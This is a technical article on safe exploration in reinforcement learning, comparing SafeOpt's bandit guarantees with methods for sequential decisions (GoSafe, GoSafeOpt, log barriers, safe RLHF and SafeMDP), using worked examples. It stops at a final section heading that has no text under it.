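# Whether safe exploration guarantees for bandits carry over to sequential decision making

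## What safe exploration guarantees in a bandit

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some trials do harm and the learner does not know beforehand which ones. A doctor tuning an implanted electrode and an engineer tuning a flying robot both face this problem. They have to try new settings to find good ones, but a few of those settings would hurt the patient or crash the robot. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) divides the research into two branches. In function exploration, the learner picks an input to an unknown function, observes the result and picks again. In the exploration of Markov decision processes, an agent moves through an environment, and each action changes the situation it faces next.

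Safe exploration has simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees in bandits than in sequential decision making. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) presented the SafeOpt algorithm and proved that, with high probability, it never evaluates an unsafe input and still finds nearly the best input that a cautious learner could find. Whether such a guarantee still holds when actions have lasting effects depends on the assumptions in its proof.

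SafeOpt works in a bandit, a repeated choice among actions in which no choice affects which actions are available later or what effects they have. The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler choosing among several machines pulls one arm per round, sees a noisy payoff, and has to divide the rounds between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. Many bandit algorithms are optimistic, meaning they pick the option whose payoff could plausibly be the highest. As a result, they regularly try bad options, which is acceptable when a gambler loses a coin but not when a patient is caused pain.

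Sui and colleagues therefore add a constraint. An input x is safe when g(x) ≥ h, where g is an unknown safety function and h is a known threshold. In round t, the learner picks an input xₜ from a finite set and observes g(xₜ) plus random noise. Every input it picks must be safe, including those in the early rounds. In SafeOpt, the learner also tries to maximize g. For example, the muscle response to a stimulation should be as strong as possible and must never fall below h.

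A guarantee about g covers only the harms that g measures. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) describes an example from tuning the flight controller of a small quadrotor. When tracking error was both the performance measure and the only safety signal for one controller, the algorithm tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. The search avoided the dangerous settings once a separate safety function capped angular velocity at 0.5 radians per second.

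### Gaussian process regression and its intervals

Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for maximizing an unknown function when few evaluations are practical but computation is plentiful. The algorithm uses a statistical model of the function to decide where to evaluate next, then updates the model with the result. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires every evaluation to be safe.

The usual model is a Gaussian process: a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) fixes the covariance between the values at x and x′. Under common kernels this covariance falls with distance, so a measurement is informative about nearby inputs and nearly uninformative about remote ones. After t measurements, collected in a vector yₜ, Gaussian process regression gives every input a mean and a variance:

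μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here Kₜ is the matrix of kernel values among the measured inputs, kₜ(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and those inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at k(x, x) and drops with every nearby measurement. It depends on where the learner measured but not on the measured values. If k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.1, a single measurement of 1.1 at x gives a mean of 1.1/1.1 = 1 and a variance of 1 − 1/1.1, about 0.09, so the standard deviation is about 0.3.

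SafeOpt turns these two numbers into an interval, μ ± √β·σ. The lower end is the pessimistic estimate of safety and the upper end the optimistic one. The delicate part is the size of β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe two gaps between a standard deviation and what safety requires. The standard deviation measures uncertainty at one input at one time, whereas SafeOpt consults the intervals at all inputs and in all rounds, so all of them have to hold together. Gaussian process regression also treats the function as random, whereas the real g is one fixed function and only the noise varies. SafeOpt needs a calibrated model, which for a chosen failure probability δ means

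P( |g(x) − μₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ √βₜ·σₜ₋₁(x) for all x and all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

No choice of β achieves this for every g, since a function could take any value between two measurements. The theory therefore restricts g by bounding its norm. Each kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), built from weighted sums of the form g(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ). The squared RKHS norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm is small for functions that vary as gradually as the kernel implies and large for functions with steep or rapid swings. SafeOpt assumes that the user knows a number B with ‖g‖ ≤ B. Fiedler and colleagues consider such a bound very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge.

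Given B, Sui and colleagues set βₜ = 2B² + 300·γₜ·log³(t/δ). The term γₜ is the maximum information gain, the most that t measurements could reveal about the function under the model, and for common kernels it grows more slowly than t. The constant 300 makes the intervals very wide. With B = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier √β in round 10 is about 211, and an interval that wide certifies almost nothing. Later analysis reduced the multiplier to B + R·√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ))), where R bounds the spread of the noise. With R = 1 and the same values for the other terms, this is about 4.2. Fiedler and colleagues also give a version that replaces γ with a determinant computed from the measured inputs. For years, though, programmers set the multiplier to a fixed number such as 2 or 3, so the proof no longer applied.

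### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt begins with a safe seed S₀, a non-empty set of inputs that the user already knows to be safe. Without one, the first evaluation could be unsafe. In each round, the algorithm computes a confidence interval at every input and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that input, so the lower end ℓₜ(x) never falls and the upper end uₜ(x) never rises. As a result, the certified set, the inputs that the data so far show to be safe, never shrinks.

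To extend the certified set beyond the seed, SafeOpt relies on a further assumption: g is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L. This means that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for any two inputs at distance d(x, x′), so that g cannot fall faster than L per unit of distance. An input x′ joins the certified set when some already certified input x satisfies

ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The seed input in the example above has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With a threshold of 0 and √β = 2, its lower bound is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If L = 1, g can fall by at most 0.4 over a distance of 0.4, so SafeOpt certifies every input within that distance of the seed. If the learner measures ten times at the seed and the results average about 1, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1, which raises both the lower bound and the certified radius to about 0.8. If the true value at the seed is 1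 and the intervals are correct, the radius can't exceed 1, however many more measurements the learner takes there. To certify inputs farther away, the learner has to measure at the newly certified inputs and use their lower bounds to certify their neighbours.

SafeOpt chooses where to measure from two lists of certified inputs. Potential maximizers are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set, so any of them might be the optimum. Expanders are the certified inputs x for which uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified x′, so a high enough measurement at x could enlarge the certified set. In the example, the upper bound is 1.6, and the seed input stays an expander as long as some uncertified input lies within distance 1.6. Each round, SafeOpt evaluates the input with the widest interval on either list and updates the model. The learner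 thus uses pessimistic bounds to certify inputs and optimistic bounds to decide which of them are worth evaluating. Once every interval on both lists is at most ε wide, where ε is the desired accuracy, the user can stop the algorithm and take the certified input with the highest lower bound.

The user has to supply the Lipschitz constant, and setting it too high or too low causes problems. Raising L from 1 to 4 in the example shrinks the radius certified at the first step to 0.1. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) tests the effect of the constant on the function e⁻ˣ + 0.05, which flattens out just above the threshold. The test uses StageOpt, a variant from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) that expands the certified set as far as it can before optimizing. When the constant was too high, StageOpt could run out of expanders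 as soon as the estimate came near the threshold. Exploration also got worse when the constant was too low. A constant that is too low also creates a more serious risk, noted by Berkenkamp and colleagues, that the algorithm will evaluate unsafe inputs.

### The two halves of the theorem

Because certification spreads outward from the seed, SafeOpt is not guaranteed to find the best input overall. Sui and colleagues therefore compare it with the best input in the seed's ε-reachable set. The construction of this set starts with S equal to the seed and assumes that g is known on S to within an error of ε. Every x′ for which g(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h holds for some x in S can then be certified as safe and added to S. This step repeats, with the same assumption about g on the larger S, until it adds no new inputs. A safe region separated from the seed by a strip of unsafe inputs stays outside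 the set, even if it contains the best input overall.

The theorem assumes the norm bound B, the Lipschitz constant L, bounded noise and a safe seed. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements then hold together:

- g(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t ≥ 1.
- From some finite round t* onwards, the input that SafeOpt would return is within ε of the best value in the ε-reachable set.

The argument for the second statement first establishes a stronger result, that SafeOpt continues until it has certified the whole ε-reachable set. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) defines complete safe exploration by this property. In the limit, the certified set must contain everything that is reachable with accuracy ε, and only what a learner with perfect measurements could have reached.

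Safety follows from a single event: every interval contains the true g, at all inputs and in all rounds. Suppose the event occurs. The seed inputs are safe by assumption. Any other certified input x′ owes its certificate to some x with ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, and therefore

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz assumption and the second from the interval at x. Once the event holds, nothing in this chain is random, so δ bounds the probability of any failure, whether there is one evaluation or a thousand. By contrast, a rule with a 5% chance of failure in each round would have about a 0.6% chance of staying safe over 100 independent rounds. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant β roughly amounts to a per-round limit on the probability of failure.

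The safety argument doesn't depend on how the learner picks among certified inputs, so any picking rule would be equally safe. Sui and colleagues tried a simpler rule, which picks the certified input with the highest upper bound. It avoided unsafe inputs as well as SafeOpt did, but it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it skipped low-reward inputs at the edge of the certified set that would have let it certify better ones.

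Discovery is what the expanders are for. As long as the certified set does not grow, both lists can only shrink, and evaluating the widest interval again and again drives the widths down at a rate of roughly √(βₜγₜ/t). Once the widths fall below ε, either the improved lower bounds certify a new input or the ε-reachable set has no uncertified inputs left. The set of inputs is finite, so the certified set can grow only finitely often. This leads to a bound on the waiting time t*, which is the smallest t with

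t / (βₜγₜ) ≥ C·(N + 1) / ε²,

where N is the number of inputs reachable with perfect measurements and C depends only on the noise. Halving ε at least quadruples the number of rounds in this bound.

The safety guarantee can hold without the exploration guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant in the practical version of their algorithm and certified an input as safe whenever the lower bound at that input cleared the threshold. This leaves the safety guarantee unchanged, since it requires only calibrated intervals, but they found it difficult to prove that the algorithm still explores everything it could. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also drops the constant and defines the reachable set through the Gaussian process model instead.

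The method behaved well in experiments. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data: ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, and muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries to 351 electrical stimulations. An optimistic algorithm without a safety rule soon picked films and electrode settings below the threshold, while SafeOpt very rarely recommended an unsafe film. In the first quadrotor test, Berkenkamp and colleagues ran 30 evaluations on the real machine without one unsafe setting. However, they used a fixed multiplier of 2 for the confidence widths, so the result supports the method but does not test the theorem. Fiedler and colleagues later built one variant with multipliers that satisfy the proof, and another whose safety depends on the Lipschitz constant and requires no norm bound.

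### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

A policy π assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. An episode is one run of H steps from a start state, where H is the horizon, and learning typically extends over K episodes. A reset returns the system to its start state between episodes. In the quadrotor tests, an episode was a five-second flight in which the quadrotor had to move one metre. The resets were imperfect, so the flights did not all begin from exactly the same position, and Berkenkamp and colleagues treated the offsets as measurement noise.

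The value of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode, V(π) = E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) and allows only policies whose expected total cost, E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)], stays within a budget d. Because the budget limits an average, individual episodes can still go far over it. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the name CMDP for a stricter problem whose constraint, g(sₜ) ≥ h at every step, is closer to SafeOpt's.

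### Four freedoms of the bandit

Sui and colleagues attribute their simpler algorithm and stronger guarantee to the fact that decisions in their setting cause no state transitions. Their proof relies on four features of the bandit setting that the theorem does not list as assumptions: the learner can evaluate any input certified as safe next, an evaluation has no lasting effect, any harm is visible immediately, and only one function is unknown.

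SafeOpt relies on free choice of the next input when it picks the one with the widest interval from anywhere on its two lists. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, describes the difference with a graph whose edges are the permitted moves from one decision to the next. In Bayesian optimization every input has an edge to every other, while in an MDP an edge exists only where some action leads from one state to another. Murali and colleagues consider a Mars rover, for which a safe spot is useful only if there is a safe path to it and away from it. Without free choice, both halves of the theorem may fail, because the most informative state may lie where the agent cannot safely go, and the agent may reach a safe state from which every action leads to an uncertified one.

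Ten measurements at the seed could cut the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1 because an evaluation has no lasting effect. All ten must measure the same function, and the seed must remain available throughout. If a stimulation tired the muscle, or a hard landing bent a rotor, g would change between rounds, and the intersection of old and new intervals might no longer contain it. The lack of lasting effects also lets the learner return to the seed after any disappointing result without any intermediate steps. In an MDP, returning requires further actions, and from some states no sequence of actions leads back.

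In a bandit, g(xₜ) measures all the harm that xₜ can do, and the learner observes it, up to noise, in the same round. The chain of inequalities above shows that an input is safe based only on its own value of g, without considering what happens afterwards. This is not enough for a car approaching a wall. Its distance from the wall may be well above any sensible threshold when it is already moving too fast to stop in time. A learner that certified states by distance alone would approve every state up to the last few before the crash.

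Finally, SafeOpt only has to learn g, because the input it will evaluate is known exactly. This remains true with several safety functions, which Berkenkamp and colleagues combine with the performance function into a single function that takes an index as an extra input, so that one calibrated model covers them all. In an MDP, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) may also be unknown. Turchetta and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2016 by assuming deterministic transitions that the agent knows. Without that knowledge, even a perfect map of the safe states is not enough to choose a safe action, because the agent cannot tell whether the action will lead to one of them.

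## Treating a whole policy as one bandit arm

The learner regains all four freedoms when it chooses whole policies instead of single actions. For example, a controller may have a few adjustable numbers, such as the gains that determine how strongly a quadrotor corrects its position and speed. Each setting a of these numbers defines a policy. The learner picks a setting, runs the policy for one episode, records its reward and safety, then resets the system and picks the next setting. This is a bandit problem in which a is the input and each episode is one evaluation.

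The safety function now scores entire episodes. A common choice is

g(a) = minₜ ḡ(sₜ),

where ḡ scores a single state, for example by its distance from the nearest obstacle, and the sₜ are the states that the system passes through under policy a. A policy that drives a car into a wall gets a low g(a) however harmless its early states look, because the crash falls within the same episode. (Harm that appears only after the episode ends still goes uncounted.) The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities, since it models only the map from a to g(a). And because every episode follows a reset, it can run any certified policy next.

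SafeOpt's theorem applies unchanged when policies replace inputs and episodes replace rounds. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove the theorem in this setting for several safety functions at once.

### What the reduction requires

The reduction works only while g(a) is a fixed function of a. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) point out that in a deterministic system the start state and the policy together determine the whole trajectory, so g depends only on a if every episode begins in the same state. If the start state varies at random, they propose adding it to the model as an input. The seed policies must then be safe from every possible start state.

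The noise term can also account for small variations, such as the offsets left by the quadrotor's imperfect resets. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, set the noise's standard deviation to 10% of the initial controller's performance. The guarantee then applies to g(a) with the noise averaged out, so a single flight from an unlucky starting position can perform worse.

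The reset has to undo everything the episode changed, which is impossible after irreversible harm. The learner also needs a safe starting policy, which Sukhija and colleagues suggest getting from a simulator, a physical model or controlled tests. This policy can perform badly. For a mobile robot, one that barely moves is enough. But its performance must exceed the threshold by some margin, because if it only just meets the threshold, SafeOpt cannot certify any neighbouring setting.

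Finally, similar settings must produce similar safety values, which is harder to satisfy in long episodes. Suppose a system follows xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ from x₀ = 1 and is safe as long as x never exceeds 2. Over 5 steps, every *a* from 0 to about 1.149 is safe. Over 50 steps, the limit drops to about 1.014 because the effect of a small difference in *a* compounds over more steps. The slope of g at the limit also grows in magnitude, from about 9 to about 99. With a Lipschitz constant large enough for the 50-step episode, the same lower bound on g certifies settings within a radius about eleven times smaller.

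### Tuning a quadrotor

The first quadrotor test used this reduction. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause tuned two gains on a grid of 10,000 combinations, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash. An ordinary Bayesian optimization algorithm would have started with one of those, because its model was least certain there. SafeOpt started from a stable but sluggish controller. It tried a few combinations close to that controller's gains, then spread out to expand the set it had certified as safe, and finally concentrated on the best combinations it had found.

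In their later work, Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the same method to conditions the learner does not control, which they call contexts. They optimized a controller for flying a circle at 1 metre per second and then treated speed as a context. The algorithm used data from slow flights to certify settings for slightly faster ones, and the quadrotor gradually reached 1.8 metres per second within the safety limits. The theorem still holds with contexts if every context that occurs has at least one certified setting. Otherwise the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

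### Safe regions away from the seed

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets past the strips of unsafe settings that stop SafeOpt by intervening during an episode, an option that the bandit view leaves out. The learner can try an uncertified policy and switch to a fallback before anything goes wrong, provided the fallback is safe from the current state.

GoSafe first runs ordinary SafeOpt from the normal start state. It then also varies the start state to certify pairs of a policy and a state from which that policy is safe. Once it has enough pairs, it tries policies outside the certified set. If the system reaches the border of the certified states, GoSafe switches to the policy paired with that state. If the episode ends without interruption, the new policy was safe, and SafeOpt can expand from there.

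Under SafeOpt's assumptions, plus Lipschitz continuity in the state and continuous monitoring, Baumann and colleagues prove that ḡ stays above the threshold throughout every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee of finding the optimum is weaker because it covers the best policy only if that policy's trajectory stays within the states that GoSafe can certify. Otherwise, GoSafe would interrupt the policy every time.

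GoSafe was used to tune two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting. It spent 20 iterations on SafeOpt and 100 on certifying start states before it began to search globally. Most of the new settings triggered the fallback policy, but the search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A Bayesian optimization method that discourages unsafe settings without ruling them out reached a similar optimum after 28 iterations in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe avoided such failures, but it needed over a hundred extra episodes to improve slightly on what SafeOpt had already found.

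Certifying start states also becomes impractical when the state has more than about three dimensions. GoSafeOpt, the successor by Sukhija and colleagues, gets its fallback policies without any extra episodes. If a safe policy a′ passes through a state s′, following a′ from s′ is safe however the system got there, because the system is Markovian. Every state visited during a safe episode therefore gives the learner another fallback pair (a′, s′).

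While it tries an uncertified policy, GoSafeOpt checks at each measurement whether some stored pair satisfies

ℓ(a′) ≥ Lₛ · (‖s − s′‖ + Ξ).

Here s is the current state, ℓ(a′) is the pessimistic estimate of g(a′) with the threshold set to 0, Lₛ is the Lipschitz constant for states, and Ξ is the farthest the system can move between two measurements. If no pair qualifies, the fallback policy takes over. For example, with ℓ(a′) = 0.5, Lₛ = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the current state must lie within 0.2 of s′. The Ξ term ensures that a fallback policy will still be safe at the next measurement.

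This argument works only when the constraint applies to the worst moment of an episode. It fails for a budget on total cost, and Sukhija and colleagues exclude such constraints. Suppose the budget is 10 and the fallback policy would add 6 from the current state. If the new policy has already accumulated 6, switching to the fallback brings the total to 12, even though the fallback policy on its own may never exceed the budget.

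The table gives the size of these experiments.

| Test | Source | Tuned parameters | Episodes | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, real quadrotor | Berkenkamp and colleagues | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| GoSafe, real pendulum | Baumann and colleagues | 2 | 120, then a global search | 0 |
| GoSafeOpt, simulated arm reaching a point | Sukhija and colleagues | 2 | 20 runs of 200 | 0.1% |
| GoSafeOpt, simulated arm following a path | Sukhija and colleagues | 4 | 20 runs of 200 | 0 |
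| GoSafeOpt, real arm following a path | Sukhija and colleagues | 3 | 3 runs of 50 | 0 |

The 0.1% is about 4 episodes in 4,000. These failures occurred during the SafeOpt stage, and Sukhija and colleagues note that wider confidence intervals would have prevented them but slowed learning. On the real arm, the algorithm settled on gains 20% above the manufacturer's in two directions, the highest values it was allowed to try, and tracked the path more accurately. Its 150 episodes without a violation are encouraging but are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2% per episode. The team used a simulator to help choose the kernel and the interval widths, and they acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

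### Why the method stops at a handful of parameters

None of these tests tuned more than four parameters. A grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 settings for two parameters, 100 million for four and 10²⁰ for ten. SafeOpt's bound on the waiting time grows with the number of reachable settings, so the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. Sukhija and colleagues compared GoSafeOpt on the path-following tasks with a variant of SafeOpt that adapts its grid as it runs, because the ordinary version was too slow for spaces of this size.

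A finer search algorithm would not remove the need for data. In the quadrotor test, the kernel's length scale was 0.05 on a range of 0.7, so changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly change performance. Each axis is 14 length scales long, so two gains make 196 patches of that size and ten would make almost 300 billion. Measurements in one patch give little information about distant ones. Even a small neural network policy has thousands of parameters. Berkenkamp and colleagues also mention that it is difficult to choose a suitable kernel in many dimensions.

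### Certifying only the next step

A learner that improves its policy in small steps doesn't need a model of the whole parameter space; it only has to ensure that the next policy is safe. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) develops such a method for high-dimensional problems and tests it on policy search. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) applies the same idea to CMDPs. The survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) describes log barriers as workable in policy spaces too large for safe Bayesian optimization.

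Let θ be the policy's parameters. The constraint margin αᵢ(θ) is the amount by which the policy's expected total cost stays below budget i, so a policy is safe when all its margins are positive. Instead of maximizing the value V(θ) directly, the learner maximizes

B(θ) = V(θ) + η · Σᵢ log αᵢ(θ),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. Its effect is visible in the gradient:

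∇B(θ) = ∇V(θ) + η · Σᵢ ∇αᵢ(θ) / αᵢ(θ).

With η = 0.1, a constraint with a margin of 1 has weight 0.1 in the update. At a margin of 0.01, its weight is 10, and the update mostly moves the policy away from the limit.

The barrier alone does not make learning safe, because an update of finite length can jump right over it. Ni and Kamgarpour identify the choice of step size as the hard part. Suppose the learner moves a distance s in some direction. Let b be an upper bound on how steeply the margin α changes in that direction, and let M bound how fast this slope itself can change. The margin then shrinks by at most b·s + M·s²/2. If the learner keeps to

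s ≤ α / (√(M·α) + 2b),

this loss is never more than α/2. With α = 0.4, b = 1 and M = 10, the longest permitted step is 0.1 and the largest possible loss is 0.15. At α = 0.1 the step shrinks to 0.033 and the loss to 0.04. Since every update leaves at least half of each margin, none can cross the limit.

Repeated halving could still bring the margins arbitrarily close to zero, and learning would then stall. To rule this out, the proofs rely on the assumption that near the limit there is always a direction in which all the nearly exhausted margins grow at a rate of at least ℓ. The margins then never fall below c·η, where the constant c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Even in the most favourable case, c is 0.083 for one constraint and about 0.00001 for three.

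The starting policy with positive margins corresponds closely to SafeOpt's safe seed, and the bounds b and M serve the same purpose as its Lipschitz constant. However, the learner needs estimates only at the current policy, so it doesn't have to collect data throughout a high-dimensional space.

In return, the barrier method gives up safety in individual episodes, since its margin limits only an expected cost. It also gives up GoSafe's search for safe regions elsewhere. Usmanova and colleagues aim for a stationary point, a policy at which the gradient offers no further improvement. Ni and Kamgarpour show that such points are nearly optimal in a CMDP, but only under assumptions about the policy class. If a much better region lies beyond an unsafe gap, as in the robot arm's parameter space, a learner that climbs the barrier objective has no way to find it.

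### Safe exploration from human feedback

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the latest version of this method to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to fine-tune language models. People judge a model's responses, and training makes well-rated responses more likely. The paper treats helpfulness as the reward and harmlessness as a constraint, and it requires every policy that generates responses during training to satisfy the constraint, not just the final one.

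The method can't compute gradients directly from human judgments, so it estimates them by trial, which is what "zeroth-order" means. It changes the parameters by a small amount μ in a random direction, generates responses from the old and new policies, and asks evaluators which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. It estimates the difference in value from the share of evaluators who prefer one response, then averages over many random directions to estimate the gradient. The margins come from separate yes-or-no judgments of whether a response is acceptable. Both policies use the same random seed to reduce noise.

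Each of these trials runs a slightly altered policy, which could be unsafe. Chen and colleagues therefore choose μ small enough that the change uses up at most half of the floor c·η. They also make the step-size rule pessimistic by using the lower end of each margin's confidence interval and the upper end of each slope's.

For m constraints, every iteration requires 2m + 1 estimates: the reward gradient, m constraint gradients and m margins. Chen and colleagues set the intervals so that they all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Over T iterations the failure probabilities can add up to Tδ, so the theorem guarantees safety with probability 1 − Tδ. With δ = 0.001, this is 0.7 after 300 iterations and 0 after 1,000. For 95% confidence over 2,000 iterations, δ has to be 0.000025. Such a small δ is practical because the required sample sizes grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With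 three constraints, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.000025 takes about 2.3 times as many samples for the same interval width. But the user has to fix T beforehand, whereas SafeOpt's δ covers any number of rounds.

The theorem also requires a starting policy with known positive margins, a correct model of how evaluators' answers depend on the quality of a response, and smooth dependence of the policy on its parameters. Long horizons are a problem here too, because M grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γᵗ is the discount Chen and colleagues apply to the reward at step t. To prove that the final policy is nearly optimal, they add assumptions under which any safe policy with a small barrier gradient is close to the best one.

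To find a policy with p parameters that is within roughly ε of the best, the method needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ + p³ε⁻⁵ trajectories and ε⁻⁸ + p⁵ε⁻⁷ human answers, up to logarithmic factors. The ε⁻⁶ term arises because the barrier gradient divides by the margins, so a small error in a margin has a large effect near the limit. The margins therefore need an accuracy of about ε², while the gradients need only ε.

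Chen and colleagues compared their log-barrier method with a primal-dual algorithm, which penalizes constraint violations and increases the penalty after they occur. They ran both for 2,000 iterations with ten random seeds on a small artificial CMDP with 18 policy parameters and three constraints. About two thirds of the primal-dual algorithm's policies violated a constraint. None of the log-barrier policies did, including the altered ones, but the log-barrier method ended with a lower reward.

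The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, over 300 iterations. The log-barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 and kept its estimated margin positive throughout. The primal-dual algorithm reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies violated the limit. The training adjusted only 8 of the model's parameters, so by that measure the experiment is not much larger than the robot tests. Other models simulated the human evaluators, and with 256 simulated evaluators per question, a full run used more than 150 million judgments.

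As with the quadrotor, the experiments support the method but don't test the theorem. In the artificial CMDP, the initial margins were between 0.26 and 0.52. Under the theorem's formula, the lower end of each margin's interval would be more than 60 below the estimate, even with δ = 0.05 and the larger of the two sample sizes, so every pessimistic margin would have been negative before the first update. The runs must therefore have used much narrower intervals than the proof requires.

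## Certifying states the agent can reach and leave again

Treating each policy as a bandit arm works only if the system returns to its start after every episode. A Mars rover instead stays where its last move took it, and it can take its next measurement only at a place it can drive to. Turchetta and colleagues developed the SafeMDP algorithm for this situation. SafeMDP certifies states as SafeOpt does, but also requires that the agent be able to enter each state safely and leave it again.

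### A corridor with a one-way exit

An agent is in a corridor of four cells, each at distance 1 from the next. The safety threshold is 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 1. Cells 1 and 2 are the safe seed, and the agent can move back and forth between them. Its measurements so far give a lower bound of 1.5 on the safety value of cell 2. The safety value of cell 3 must then be at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so cell 3 is safe. For cell 4 the same rule gives only 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so cell 4 stays uncertified.

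SafeOpt would evaluate cell 3 next, since a high value there would certify cell 4. In a bandit, that evaluation doesn't limit later choices. But suppose the floor drops between cells 2 and 3, so that the agent can't climb back, and the only exit from cell 3 leads to cell 4. After measuring cell 3, the agent would have to enter cell 4, whether or not it is safe. SafeMDP must therefore keep the agent out of cell 3, although cell 3 itself is safe.

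A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published SafeMDP, asked why an agent that is always in a safe state needs a way back. One reason, as the corridor shows, is that the agent's next move may be both compulsory and unsafe. Another is that even if the agent could wait in cell 3 forever without violating a constraint, it could never explore anything else.

Further measurements at cell 2 might solve the problem by raising the lower bound there to 2, which would certify cell 4 as well. If cell 4 has an exit back to cell 1, the agent can then return to safety from cell 3 through cell 4, so SafeMDP allows the visit to cell 3. But if the true value at cell 2 is 1.8, a correct lower bound never reaches 2, and SafeMDP never allows the visit, even if cell 4 is safe.

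### Three operators and their limit

Turchetta and colleagues consider a finite set of states and a known function f, where f(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s. They define three operators, each of which takes a set of states S and returns a set that contains it. The first collects the states that an agent could certify if it knew g on S to within an error of ε:

safe_ε(S) = S ∪ {s : g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S}.

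This is the rule that SafeOpt's ε-reachable set already uses. The second operator collects the states that the agent can enter from S in one move:

reach(S) = S ∪ {s : s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in S and some action a}.

The third concerns the way back. For a set C of states that the agent may pass through,

ret(C, S) = S ∪ {s in C : f(s, a) is in S for some action a}

contains the states in C from which one move leads into S. Applying it again, with the result in place of S, adds the states that are two moves away, and so on. Because the number of states is finite, this process stops growing. Its limit, ret*(C, S), contains every state in C from which some path through C leads back to S.

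Wachi, Sui and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, illustrate the two requirements with an island of safe states surrounded by unsafe ones, which is not reachable, and a basin that the agent can enter but not leave, which is not returnable.

An agent that wants to explore safely can add only the states that pass all three tests:

R_ε(S) = safe_ε(S) ∩ reach(S) ∩ ret*(safe_ε(S), S).

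In the corridor, let S contain cells 1 and 2, with a true value of 1.5 at cell 2 and ε = 0. Cell 3 belongs to safe₀(S) and reach(S), but not to ret*, because its only exit leads to cell 4, which is outside safe₀(S). The intersection is therefore S, and exploration ends. If the agent could move both ways between cells 2 and 3, the intersection would also contain cell 3.

Repeatedly applying R_ε to the seed S₀ gives a limit, R*_ε(S₀), that replaces SafeOpt's ε-reachable set as the standard for complete exploration. The agent can enter new territory one move at a time, certifying as it goes, so one-step reachability is enough for entry, but it must certify the entire way back before the first visit. If a one-way loop passes through three new cells before returning to familiar ones, the agent must certify all three before entering the first.

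### How SafeMDP chooses and reaches its targets

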